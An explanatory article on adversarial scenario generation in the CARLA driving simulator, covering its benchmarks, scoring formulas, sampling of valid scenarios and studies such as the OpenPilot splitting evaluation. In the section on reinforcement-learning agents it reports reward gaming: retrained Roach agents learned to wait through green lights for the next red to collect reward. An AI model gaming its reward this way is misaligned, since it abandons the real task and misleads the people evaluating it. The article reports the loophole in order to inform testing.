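# Adversarial Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving in the CARLA Simulator

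## CARLA, the agents tested in it and how they are scored

CARLA (short for Car Learning to Act) is an open-source simulator for autonomous driving research. It renders a town in three dimensions, moves cars, cyclists and pedestrians through it under simulated physics, and gives a driving program readings like those from a real car's cameras and laser scanners. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) presented the simulator in *CARLA*, along with a first comparison of three self-driving designs: a classic pipeline of separate modules, a neural network trained by imitation, and one trained by trial and error.

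Adversarial scenario generation is the search for traffic situations in which a driving policy fails. The policy, or agent, is the program being tested, and the car it controls is the ego vehicle. Researchers run this search in simulators because it would be unsafe with real cars on public roads.

CARLA has two current release lines. The older one runs on version 4.26 of the Unreal game engine. Its latest release is 0.9.16, which project member MattRoweEAIF announced in *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (2025), and which was still the newest entry on CARLA's own list of announcements in April 2026. The newer line began with version 0.10.0, which moved the simulator to Unreal Engine 5.5 for better graphics, according to MattRoweEAIF's *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (2024). Benchmarks use older versions, with the main public competition still shipping with a package that builds on 0.9.14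 and many of the research results below coming from 0.9.15.

### A single test run

CARLA splits its work between a server and one or more clients. The server computes the physics, draws the scene and updates the state of the world. A client is a program, usually in Python, that connects to the server and requests changes, such as a new car at a given place or heavier rain. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) counts this design among the simulator's strengths because it separates the heavy computation from the agent's logic.

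The CARLA Leaderboard is the project's public competition for driving agents. Each run starts from a route file, which fixes the ego vehicle's start, destination and path, sets the weather and lists the traffic situations along the way. The Leaderboard code loads the town, puts the ego vehicle at the start, mounts its sensors and adds other vehicles at random locations. CARLA's built-in Traffic Manager drives the other vehicles, while separate scripts control the actors in the planned situations.

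At every time step, the Leaderboard passes the latest sensor data to the agent, which returns a control command with values for steering, throttle and brake. The server applies the command and advances the world by one step. In synchronous mode, according to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, the server waits for a "ready to go" message from the client before each step. Simulated time therefore stops while a large neural network computes, so a slow agent is at no disadvantage.

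CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* allow an agent up to eight cameras, two laser scanners (lidar), four radars, a satellite positioning receiver, a motion sensor and a speedometer. The agent also receives its route as a list of points with instructions such as "turn left at the intersection". Neighbouring points can be hundreds of metres apart, so the agent must find its own way along the road between them. A run ends early if the car strays more than 30 metres from the route, if the agent does nothing for 180 simulated seconds, or if the route takes too long.

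This is closed-loop testing, in which the policy's actions change what it meets next. If the car drifts left, the next camera image shows the road from further left, and the policy must act on that image. An open-loop test replays a recording of expert driving and measures how closely the policy's actions match the expert's, so errors never build up. A search for crashes needs closed-loop testing because a crash usually follows a chain of decisions.

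### Maps, waypoints and spawn points

A CARLA map consists of a 3D model of the town and a road description in OpenDRIVE, a standard file format for lanes, junctions and signs. CARLA's *Maps and navigation* lists eight towns. Town01 is a small layout of T-junctions, Town03 has a roundabout and a five-lane junction, Town04 has a highway loop, and Town07 is rural, with narrow roads and hardly any traffic lights. Some benchmarks also use the much larger Town12 and Town13.

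Client programs read the road description through waypoints. A waypoint is a point on a lane, stored with the lane's direction, width and type at that point, the markings on either side, the permitted lane changes and whether the point lies inside a junction. A program can request the next waypoint at a chosen distance ahead of any other. Where the road forks, it receives a list with one waypoint per branch. It can repeat the request from each new waypoint to build a path that stays on the road and runs in the legal direction.

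Each map also comes with a list of spawn points, which are recommended locations for creating vehicles. If a spawn point is already occupied, CARLA fails to create the new vehicle. A test generator that requests ten cars without checking whether each one was created may therefore run a scenario with only eight.

### Agents trained by imitation

Imitation learning (IL) trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded driving. Human driving data is expensive to collect in a simulator, so the expert in CARLA is usually a privileged agent, a program that reads the simulator's internal state, such as the exact position and speed of every vehicle. The student policy then learns to produce the same actions from sensor data alone. This two-stage method is called "Learning by Cheating".

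TransFuser v6, a recent example from *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025), combines cameras, lidar and radar to predict a path and a target speed. Its predecessor learned from PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert that plans a route over the lane graph and forecasts collisions from the exact outlines and motion of all other vehicles. Such an expert brakes for pedestrians whom no camera can see and drives through gaps that are safe only with perfect speed measurements, so the student's sensor data lacks the information that explains these actions.

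Nguyen and colleagues therefore built LEAD, a restricted version of the expert that ignores vehicles and people outside the student's camera view, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves wider margins when it turns across oncoming traffic. Although LEAD drove no better than the original expert, training the older student on its demonstrations raised the student's score from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on Longest6 v2, a benchmark of 36 routes of up to about two kilometres. A policy's failures may thus come from the expert that taught it, which matters when deciding what to repair after finding a crash.

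### Agents trained by reinforcement

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Delavari and colleagues reviewed roughly 100 CARLA studies and found that more than 80% used model-free methods, in which the policy learns from experience without building a predictive model of its surroundings.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained their agent with one such method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how far each update can move the policy. Their agent is privileged. Its input is a map-like picture from above, drawn from the simulator's true state, so it has no perception problem to solve. The reward at time step *t* is

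r_t = RC_t × ∏ p_t − T

where RC_t is the percentage of the route covered in that step. The factors p_t lie between 0 and 1 and shrink the reward for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision or a red-light violation ends the episode and costs a further T = 1. There are only 100 points of route to collect, so the policy cannot earn endless reward by exploiting a loophole.

Earlier reward designs had loopholes. Roach, an older RL agent, earned reward for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. When Jaeger and colleagues retrained it, some copies learned to sit through the green phase and wait for the next red. Testers who look only for mistakes a human driver would make will miss failures like this.

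CaRL scored 64 points on Longest6 v2 after training on 300 million samples, while Roach scored 22. PDM-Lite scored 73, but it reads the upcoming scenario and its parameters from the Leaderboard, which no real car could do.

The two training methods can also be combined. In *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021), Zhang, Liniger and colleagues trained an agent called Roach with reinforcement learning, then used it as the privileged expert for a single-camera agent to imitate.

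### The predefined scenarios

In CARLA, a scenario is a traffic situation placed on a map, with its actors, their behaviour and its numerical parameters. ScenarioRunner, the project's companion software, runs scenarios. CARLA's *List of Supported Scenarios* describes the early ones. In one, the ego vehicle follows a car that slows and stops. In another, a cyclist rides into the ego vehicle's path during a right turn. In a third, a vehicle runs a red light while the ego vehicle has green.

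The first Leaderboard took ten scenarios from the pre-crash typology of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which classifies the situations that come just before crashes. CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios* still gives the number as ten in its opening, but its list now has 21 numbered types and three variants. Leaderboard 2.0 added most of the new ones, including a parked car that opens its door into the lane, an ambulance approaching from behind, an oncoming car that swerves across the centre line on a bend, and a highway exit that requires crossing a lane of moving traffic. Other counts are higher because they split the types more finely. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, give 38 types for the routes in Town13.

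CARLA's *Get started with Leaderboard 2.1* describes the new scenarios as too challenging for the Traffic Manager, CARLA's own automatic driving system. The project instead supplies recordings of people driving each new scenario with a perfect score. Any generated test might be unsolvable, and the recordings show that these scenarios can be solved, but only in the versions recorded. The same scenario with a faster cyclist or a shorter gap might be impossible to complete safely.

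The Leaderboard provides 90 training routes, 20 validation routes and 20 test routes. The routes used for the official ranking are secret. The provided routes are long, averaging about 12 kilometres in the validation set, and the set is small for training.

Bench2Drive, now the default closed-loop benchmark for agents that drive from sensor data, has 220 routes of about 150 metres. Each route is built around one scenario, so a failure can be traced directly to the scenario that caused it. The benchmark's training data cover 44 scenario types, 23 weather conditions and 12 towns, according to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026).

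A Bench2Drive score does not always reflect the agent's own steering. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that the benchmark's default controller sometimes replaces the agent's steering with an angle toward the next route point. In some scenarios it does this in more than half of all frames. They switched this off on a ten-route subset and compared two widely cited agents. UniAD fell from 53.4 points to 19.8, while VAD stayed at about 52. A dummy that ignored its sensors and rolled toward the route point at five metres per second scored 48.6. Ten routes is a small sample, but a drop of more than 30 points for one agent and none for the other is hard to attribute to noise.

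### The driving score

The Leaderboard's main measure is the driving score. For each route *i* it multiplies the percentage of the route completed, R_i, by an infraction penalty, P_i:

driving score = R_i × P_i

The penalty starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. The overall score is the average over all routes. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* already used this product, and later versions compute the penalty differently.

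Under version 2.0 every infraction multiplies the penalty by a fixed factor, as CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* set out:

P_i = ∏_j p_j^(n_j)

Here p_j is the factor for infraction type *j* and n_j is the number of times it occurred. An agent that completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle (0.60) and runs one red light (0.70) scores 80 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 33.6.

Version 2.1, in force since March 2025, does change the formula:

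P_i = 1 / (1 + Σ_j c_j × n_j)

The same drive now gives 80 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 38.1.

| Infraction | Factor p (version 2.0) | Coefficient c (version 2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Failure to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 |
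| Scenario timeout (four minutes) | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Both versions also penalise driving much slower than nearby traffic, and neither gives credit for distance covered off the road.

CARLA's developers changed the formula because teams had learned to exploit it. Under version 2.0, an agent that hits a vehicle in every tenth of a route scores 7.2 if it stops after two tenths (20 × 0.60²) but only 0.6 if it finishes (100 × 0.60¹⁰), so stopping early is the best strategy. Under version 2.1, the same agent scores 8.3 if it stops there and 12.5 if it finishes. The two versions nearly agree for a single infraction: one vehicle collision leaves 60% of the score under the old formula and 59% under the new. The choice of version therefore has a large effect on scores for a twelve-kilometre route but very little on those for a short route with a single scenario.

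Much of the research still uses the 2.0 rules, including the results of Nguyen and colleagues and Jaeger and colleagues. Bench2Drive uses the official score without the penalty for slow driving, as *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes that the agent finishes in time with no infraction. The success rate is often more useful to someone looking for failures, because a driving score combines how often an agent fails with how badly it fails.

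### How good the best agents are

DRIFT, an imitation agent with a small language model attached, has the highest Bench2Drive result in a comparison from November 2026. In *DRIFT*, Aghajanzadeh, Wong and colleagues (2026) report a driving score of 97.03 and a success rate of 89.39%. Without the language model, the agent scores 95.97. They treat the gain from the language model as only indicative because they chose how often to run it using scores on the same benchmark.

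| Agent | Type | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success rate | Longest6 v2 driving score | Town13 driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | IL, sensors | 97.03 | 89.39% | – | – |
| BridgeDrive | IL, sensors | 96.34 | 89.25% | – | – |
| TransFuser v6 | IL, sensors | 95.2 | 86.8% | 62 | 3.5 |
| SimLingo | IL, sensors | 85.07 | 67.27% | 22 | – |
| CaRL | RL, privileged | – | – | 64 | – |
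| PDM-Lite | Rules, privileged | 97.0 | 92.3% | 73 | 36.3 |

DRIFT's driving score matches that of an expert that can read the simulator's state, but DRIFT still commits an infraction or fails to finish on about 23 of the 220 routes. The LEAD expert completes 96.6% of the routes without an infraction, so nearly all of them are solvable, and most of DRIFT's failures must be due to its own driving.

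An agent that does well on single scenarios can still score very low on long routes. TransFuser v6 drops from 95.2 on Bench2Drive to 3.5 in Town13, a town that Nguyen and colleagues had kept out of its training data. Part of the drop comes from the unfamiliar town, but training there raises the score only to 5.3. A larger part comes from penalties, which compound over a long route. A Town13 route contains roughly 100 scenarios, so an agent that runs a red light in one scenario out of eight would collect about twelve penalties, leaving less than 2% of its score under the 2.0 formula.

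Scores also vary between identical runs. The *FAQ* for the LEAD code gives the usual variation as 1–2 points on Bench2Drive and 5–7 on Longest6 v2, so the top three agents on Bench2Drive are nearly tied. Because of this randomness, a crash in one run may not happen again in the next.

### What makes a scenario adversarial

All the scenarios so far were fixed in advance, without regard to the agent being tested. An adversarial scenario is chosen to make a particular policy fail, usually by running the policy many times and using each result to pick the next scenario. The search varies things that also vary in ordinary traffic, such as where the other cars start, how fast they go, when a pedestrian steps out, or how hard it rains.

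Attacks on a driving agent's camera image are a different kind of test from adversarial scenarios. *PCLA* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella, 2025) describes two such attacks from earlier work. In one, false lines painted on the road made the car turn the wrong way. In the other, a printed patch at the roadside made the car steer toward it and crash. The danger in these cases comes only from the policy misreading the image, whereas an adversarial scenario contains a physical hazard that even a driver with perfect eyesight would have to deal with. A patch on a billboard does not affect a privileged agent such as CaRL, but a car that cuts in front of the agent does.

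The Leaderboard code is poorly suited to building such scenarios because, as Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues point out, users can set the number of other vehicles but not where each one starts or goes. Their software, PCLA, extracts nine trained agents from the Leaderboard so that researchers can use them in any CARLA scene.

CARLA counts a rear-end collision against the ego vehicle even when the other car drove into it, and Jaeger and colleagues list such crashes as one of CaRL's two main kinds of failure. A search that rewards collisions without checking who caused them can therefore succeed by making another car hit the ego vehicle from behind.

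## Why unconstrained random sampling fails

The simplest way to generate a driving test is to draw every value at random, including each car's position, heading, speed and destination, and the weather. On a CARLA map, almost every scenario drawn this way is useless. Cars start on lawns, face the wrong way or sit a metre from a wall, and the tester learns nothing about the driving policy from a crash under those conditions.

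A scenario has to meet five conditions before its result means much:

- Every actor has free space around it.
- Every vehicle's position and heading fit a lane.
- A connected route leads from the ego vehicle's start to its destination.
- The traffic rules hold, and the road has the features that the scenario needs.
- Some achievable driving behaviour avoids the failure, which makes the scenario solvable.

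CARLA enforces only the condition about free space. The test generator has to take care of the others.

### What CARLA checks and what it lets through

To create a vehicle, a program gives CARLA a blueprint (the model of car) and a transform (its location and rotation). CARLA's *Actors and blueprints* explains that the request fails if the new vehicle would collide with a static object or another actor. CARLA's *ActorSpawnResult.h* lists every possible outcome: success, an invalid description, a collision or an unknown error. None of these concerns lanes, directions or traffic rules, so CARLA will create a car on a lawn or sideways across a highway as long as nothing else occupies the space.

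The collision check also covers only a single instant. A car that starts three metres behind a parked truck at 20 metres per second passes the check and hits the truck 0.15 seconds later. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) generates tests for several self-driving cars at once in two other simulators. Its method also requires enough distance between cars in the same lane to avoid a collision.

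Checking that a car is on a lane takes a separate query to CARLA's get_waypoint function. By default, the function moves the given location to the centre of the nearest driving lane and returns a waypoint there, even if the original point is inside a building. According to CARLA's *Python API reference*, it returns nothing for an off-road point only when the program switches this projection off, and the current code in *client/Map.cpp* works the same way. A generator that uses the default call as its on-road test will therefore accept every point on the map. The generator also has to compare the car's heading with the lane direction stored in the waypoint. Inside a junction, where several lanes cross the same spot, it must also identify which lane the car should follow.

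A car can be correctly placed in its lane and still have no legal route to its destination. Suppose it starts just past a highway exit and its destination is on the exit ramp. If the highway runs off the edge of the map, no route exists. If the highway forms a loop, as in Town04, the route may go all the way round. CARLA's route planner, improved in *release 0.9.5* (2019), searches the road network for a path between two points. When it finds none, the script stops with an error like the one a user posted in *Spawning agents in carla sumo co-simulation*, a discussion in CARLA's code repository. This check only happens in programs that request a route.

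Many scenario types also need a particular kind of road. The release notes for CARLA's ScenarioRunner describe one scenario in which a car cuts in from a parking lane, another in which a vehicle forces its way onto a highway, and a third in which the ego vehicle turns across a busy bicycle lane. An earlier version of the official software could break the simulation when a script included a lane change that the road made impossible.

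Normally one traffic light in a CARLA junction is green while the others stay red, but a script can override this. A generator that picks each colour at random can give green to two crossing roads, and a policy that obeys traffic law may then drive into the side of another car. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to write variants of known failures, then checks each variant before running it in CARLA. Actors must be in valid road areas, the mission must remain possible, and a variant of a red-light failure must still take the ego vehicle past a relevant traffic light.

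Solvability is the hardest condition to check because it depends on how the ego vehicle could have driven. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 50 km/h, takes half a second to react and brakes at 8 m/s². It covers 6.9 metres before braking and 12.1 while braking, so it needs 19 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, braking alone cannot prevent the collision. At 30 km/h, the car would stop in 8.5 metres. The scenario is therefore solvable if the run begins 100 metres back, where a careful driver would see the van and slow down, but unsolvable if it begins 15 metres from the pedestrian at 50 km/h with no room to swerve.

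CARLA has no function that determines whether the tested car can still stay safe. *FREA* (2024) learns to estimate the states from which it can, then trains other cars in CARLA to threaten it without forcing it out of those states.

### How rarely a random draw is usable

An invented map shows how quickly the waste grows. The map measures 400 by 400 metres and has 3 kilometres of two-lane road, 7 metres wide. The road covers 21,000 of the map's 160,000 square metres, so a random point is on the road 13% of the time. A random heading falls within 10 degrees of the lane direction with a probability of 20/360, or 5.6%. One car is therefore well placed in about 0.7% of draws:

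0.131 × 0.056 ≈ 0.0073

For five cars sampled independently, the probability that all five have a valid position and heading is 0.0073⁵, or about 2 in 100 billion. This does not yet account for gaps, routes, rules or solvability.

The time needed to get one well-placed set of cars depends on whether the program checks their positions before or after simulating each draw. Simulating ten seconds of driving for every draw would take about 15,000 years of simulated time. Checking the draws against the map file first, at a million per second, would take 13 hours.

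Random sampling needs far fewer attempts if it redraws only the badly placed cars. Each car then takes 137 attempts on average, so all five take fewer than 700 on average. This works because one car's lane and heading don't restrict another's. Conditions that involve several cars, such as a minimum gap, still require checking the whole set.

Sampling positions directly on the road is better still. The generator picks a lane with probability proportional to its length, then a random distance along it. CARLA's function get_waypoint_xodr converts the road number, lane number and distance into a waypoint, which also gives the car its heading. The generator therefore samples a lane and a distance instead of two coordinates and an angle, and every draw puts the car in a lane facing the right way.

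Placing cars on roads and taking their headings from the road still produces some invalid scenes, but not many. On the invented map, which has 6 kilometres of lane, two of the five 4.5-metre cars overlap in about 1.5% of draws. Requiring 20 metres of clear road between cars in the same lane raises the rejection rate to about 8%, so about 92 draws in 100 pass, compared with 2 in 100 billion with unconstrained sampling. The generator built by Cavaleri and colleagues places cars in the same way. In its worst run on an urban map, 29 of 490 scenarios were invalid, or about 6%, even though it also required a reachable destination.

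Lane sampling leaves out some things that happen on real roads. Every car sits exactly in the centre of its lane, and none is parked half on the pavement or driving the wrong way. A generator can restore some of this variety with small random offsets in position and heading, but it has to add wrong-way drivers and badly parked cars deliberately.

### How rejection changes the mix of tests

Discarding invalid draws, known as rejection sampling, is how working generators usually handle the remaining conditions. Scenic, a programming language for describing traffic scenes, has a "require" statement for this purpose. If p(x) is the probability of drawing scenario *x* in the first place, the distribution after rejection is

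p(x | valid) = p(x) × 1[valid] / Z

The term 1[valid] equals 1 for a valid scenario and 0 for an invalid one. Z is the total probability of all valid scenarios, which is also the share of draws the generator keeps. Dividing by Z makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

Rejection preserves the relative odds of any two valid scenarios. If one was twice as likely as the other before, it still is. The odds between whole groups of scenarios can shift a great deal, however, because some groups lose more draws than others. For a group *k*, such as one road or one scenario type,

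p(k | valid) = p(k) × Z_k / Z

where Z_k is the share of draws from that group that pass.

Suppose a generator on a rural map with few traffic lights is set to choose two types of test with equal probability. In one, the car ahead brakes suddenly. In the other, a crossing car runs a red light. If 90% of the braking draws are valid but only 5% of the red-light draws are, the finished set contains about 95% braking tests and 5% red-light tests, despite the equal setting. A policy that fails 2% of the braking tests and 30% of the red-light tests would have an overall failure rate of 3.5% on this set, compared with 16% on an even mix.

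The solution is to choose the type first, then draw scenarios of that type until one is valid. This preserves the even mix, although the red-light tests need 18 times as many draws.

Other shortcuts cause similar distortions. A generator that moves off-road points to the nearest lane will crowd cars onto roads beside large empty areas, because all the points that fall in those areas are moved to those roads. A generator that ignores length when choosing a lane is as likely to put a car on a ten-metre lane inside a junction as on a 500-metre highway lane. Both shortcuts change what an average over the scenarios means, though neither makes a scenario invalid.

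Official benchmarks have this problem too. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises the CARLA Leaderboard for adding up failures from ordinary, critical and abnormal test cases without accounting for how often such cases occur in real traffic. Such a benchmark can pass a bad policy or fail a good one. Duplicate scenarios also distort the count. In one example from the paper, only 4 scenarios were distinct, and 48 others differed from them only in objects that did not affect the ego vehicle's driving.

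### Which rules apply to whom

The tester chooses how the ego vehicle starts, so the start has to be legal. If the car starts in the oncoming lane, or past the stop line at a red light, the policy is penalized for a violation the tester caused. Once the run begins, the policy controls the car, so any violation by the ego vehicle is a test result. Discarding every run in which the ego vehicle ran a red light would remove failures the test is meant to find.

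Surrounding traffic is different because the tester controls it throughout, and the purpose of a test can be to expose the ego vehicle to illegal behaviour seen in real drivers. In one of CARLA's official scenarios, another vehicle runs a red light. In another scenario, described in the CARLA release notes, oncoming vehicles stray into the ego vehicle's lane, and the ego vehicle has to move off-centre to make room.

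A rule-breaking road user makes a fair test if people really behave that way and the ego vehicle has enough time and space to respond. For example, a car that runs a red light in plain view 40 metres away can be a fair test, but one that accelerates into the back of an ego vehicle waiting at a red light is not, because the ego vehicle could escape only by running the light. Random placement also produces many unrealistic rule-breakers, such as a row of cars parked across a motorway.

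Sometimes the ego vehicle has to bend a traffic rule. In several ScenarioRunner scenarios, an accident or a parked obstacle blocks the lane, and the ego vehicle can only get past by using the oncoming lane. A validity check that never let it leave its own side of the road would label these scenarios unsolvable. The software can switch its wrong-direction test on or off during a scenario, which suggests that its developers ran into the same problem.

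### Invalid scenarios and rare ones

Researchers sometimes don't distinguish unrealistic scenarios from rare ones. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2022), who present a CARLA testing platform in *ADEPT*, warn that careless generation produces impractical scenarios. They give the example of an obstacle that suddenly appears in the middle of the road, which they call meaningless because it rarely happens.

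Unconstrained random sampling can make an obstacle appear directly in front of the car, where no driver could anticipate it. The scenario is a poor test for that reason, not because it is rare. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu et al., 2022) gives the example of a child who runs into the road after a ball. That is also rare, but a driving policy ought to handle it, because the child may be visible before reaching the road.

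Invalid scenarios should therefore have zero probability, while rare ones should keep their small probabilities. A tester may run rare scenarios far more often than they occur if the final failure estimate corrects for this, but no such correction can make an invalid scenario usable.

Rejection removes the invalid scenarios and leaves the rare ones just as hard to find. Suppose a policy fails in a fraction *p* of valid scenarios. The tester draws *N* of them independently and uses the observed share of failures as an estimate of *p*, a method known as naive Monte Carlo. The variance of this estimate is p(1 − p)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by *p* gives its relative standard error:

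ε = √((1 − p) / (N × p))

Solving for the number of runs gives

N = (1 − p) / (p × ε²)

Random sampling needs 0.9999 / (0.0001 × 0.01), or about one million, runs to estimate a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 with a relative error of 10%. A million runs produce about 100 failures, and random variation in a count of 100 is about 10, or 10%. If each run simulates ten seconds of driving, the total is about 116 days of simulated time.

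Finding one failure takes much less work than measuring how often failures occur:

| Failure probability | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Runs to measure the rate with 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 900 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 99,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 999,900 |

The top row is relevant to current CARLA agents because even DRIFT fails about 11% of the Bench2Drive routes. When a policy fails that often, random sampling from a well-designed set of scenarios finds failures within a few dozen runs, and search can improve on it only slightly. The advantage of search grows as failures become rarer. A study that reports many crashes therefore needs to show how many crashes random sampling would have found in the same set of valid scenarios.

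### OpenPilot in Town04

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) made that comparison in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. They tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from Comma AI that had already driven more than 10 million miles on public highways under human supervision. OpenPilot uses neural networks to interpret camera images and a conventional planner to choose the car's path.

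The test took place on a one-kilometre stretch of road in Town04, with a straight section, a right-hand bend and another straight section. Six cars took part, one of them driven by OpenPilot, and each run lasted at most ten seconds. Norden and colleagues avoided most invalid starts through their choice of distribution:

- **Position along the road:** between 200 and 700 metres from its beginning, with the middle of that range most likely.
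- **Position across the lane:** within 25 centimetres of the centre.
- **Starting speed:** between 15 and 25 metres per second (54 to 90 km/h), again with the middle most likely.
- **Weather:** random cloud, sun height and water on the road. Rain fell only when cloudiness reached 70 on CARLA's scale, so no run had rain from a clear sky.
- **Other drivers:** a neural network trained to imitate human highway driving. Random changes to 404 of its weights made the drivers behave differently from run to run.

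Together these came to 426 random numbers per scenario. The team measured danger by time to collision, the time until two cars would touch if both kept their current velocities. They scored each run by the lowest time to collision between OpenPilot's car and any other car, and counted a score below 0.1 seconds as a failure.

To reach such rare events, Norden and colleagues used adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one very small probability into a chain of larger ones. The algorithm works as follows:

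1. Draw a set of scenarios from the starting distribution (450 in the main comparison) and simulate them all.
2. Rank them by danger and discard a fixed share of the safest.
3. Use the cut-off as the new danger level, and record what share of the scenarios fell below it.
4. Fill the empty places with copies of the dangerous scenarios that remain.
5. Change the copies through a series of small random steps that keep them consistent with the traffic distribution and below the new level.
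6. Repeat until the level reaches 0.1 seconds, then multiply the recorded shares together.

For example, if each round keeps the most dangerous tenth of its scenarios, four rounds reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Estimating four probabilities of 1 in 10 takes far fewer runs than estimating one of 1 in 10,000 directly. In theory, the relative variance for an event of probability p grows with log(1/p), compared with 1/p for naive sampling.

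The team then trained a second neural network, a normalising flow, on the failures that splitting had found. A normalising flow turns random noise into new samples that resemble its training data, so most of the scenarios it produced were dangerous. To keep the failure estimate unbiased, the team weighted each sample by its probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability under the flow.

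With the same number of simulations, splitting alone reduced the variance of the estimate by up to ten times compared with naive sampling, but only for events rarer than about 1 in 1,000. Naive sampling was more efficient for more common events. Adding the flow made the variance about 100 times lower than with naive sampling, so naive sampling would need about 100 times as many simulations for the same precision. The flow also sampled about 1,000 times as many of the most dangerous events. The comparison was fair because both methods used the same traffic distribution and the naive sampler's simulation count included the runs used for splitting.

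OpenPilot failed in roughly 1 in 10,000 runs, equivalent to once every 1,250 miles. This reference value came from about 160,000 naive runs, which would contain only about 16 failures at this rate, so its relative error is about 25%. The rate also depends on how well the simulated weather and drivers match real ones.

The failures formed four clusters, each combining direct sunlight or rain with a small or large speed difference between the cars. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the vision system correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planner gave this uncertainty too little weight and accelerated into the other car, a fault that testing either component alone would have missed.

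Some of the failures may not have been fair tests of OpenPilot. The starting distribution drew each car's position independently and set no minimum gap, so two cars could begin almost touching, and the run could count as a failure before OpenPilot had done anything. The danger measure also did not account for blame, so a car closing in from behind counted as much as one ahead. Norden and colleagues regarded blame as subjective but noted that a tester could build it into the measure. They also acknowledged that a real car might have avoided some of the crashes, because most cars running OpenPilot had radar and CARLA had no radar model at the time.

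## Generating routes and scenarios from the map

Two research teams have written programs that place scenarios on CARLA's maps by sampling at random from the places where each scenario fits. Both teams needed the scenarios for training rather than testing, and CARLA had too few ready-made ones for that purpose.

### The shortage of hand-made scenarios

The Leaderboard's scenario definitions are handwritten, so they are few and unevenly spread. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* that InterurbanAdvancedActorFlow scenarios appear only six times in the commonly used training routes, while other types appear 40 times.

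Teams that train agents by imitation usually cut the long routes into short pieces with one scenario each, then repeat the rare ones. The repeats show the same junction with cars behaving in much the same way, so the network may learn to recognise the place instead of the hazard. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports problems of this kind in an imitation agent upgraded for Leaderboard 2.0. The agent understood scenes poorly because it had met too few kinds of obstacle, and it overfitted to a fixed set of expert trajectories.

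According to Delavari and colleagues, reinforcement learning researchers also build most of their scenarios by hand, and most of their studies use only a few towns, mainly the simple Town01 and Town02.

The shortage is worse for reinforcement learning because it uses so much data. To train CaRL, Jaeger and colleagues ran 128 simulators at once and collected 65,536 time steps per round. PPO trained on each batch three times and then discarded it. At ten steps per simulated second, the full 300 million steps come to about 8,300 hours of driving. That would be about 137,000 kilometres at the trained agent's average speed of 16.4 km/h, although the real distance was probably shorter because an untrained policy crashes early. With only the hand-made definitions, the agent would have kept repeating the same routes, and the team expected it to overfit.

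### How the CaRL script builds a route

Jaeger and colleagues wrote a script that makes one route at a time:

1. Pick a random point from the map's network of lanes.
2. Extend the route one metre at a time, taking a random branch at each junction. Outside junctions, change lane with a probability of 10%.
3. Stop when the route is one kilometre long.
4. Check the route, for example by testing whether the ego vehicle can spawn at the first point. If a check fails, discard the route.
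5. About every 100 metres, pick a random scenario type and draw its parameters.
6. Try to set up the scenario with the Leaderboard's own code. Keep it if the setup works and it passes the other checks. If not, try another type, until none are left.

A finished route has up to ten scenarios. Some types also have special rules for what they need from the road.

The script picks each parameter's value according to how often that value occurs in CARLA's hand-made scenarios. If 30% of the hand-made versions of a scenario used a certain crossing speed, about 30% of the generated ones would too. This keeps the values realistic by CARLA's standards, but it also carries over any habits of the people who wrote the originals.

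Because the script follows the lane network from point to point, the ego vehicle starts in a lane, faces the right way and always has a connected route. Trying to set up the scenario catches many other problems, such as a scenario that needs a junction where there is none. Neither step tests whether a scenario is solvable. For example, a crossing speed that leaves enough time to react at the original junction may leave too little at a junction where the ego vehicle cannot see as far.

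The script's output also had to load quickly. The standard Leaderboard code can take up to a minute to reset between runs, partly because it plans a new route each time. Jaeger and colleagues generated a fixed set of routes, computed the paths once and stored them on disk for all their experiments. They also kept each simulator in a single town and left out the largest maps, including Town12, the Leaderboard's training town.

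### Why not a learned generator

Jaeger and colleagues considered self-play, in which the policy also drives the other vehicles, and learned methods for generating dangerous traffic. They call these approaches more principled than their own script, but rejected them because the approaches, which only change how cars move, can't produce some of the scenarios that Leaderboard 2.0 requires, such as construction sites, opening car doors and emergency vehicles.

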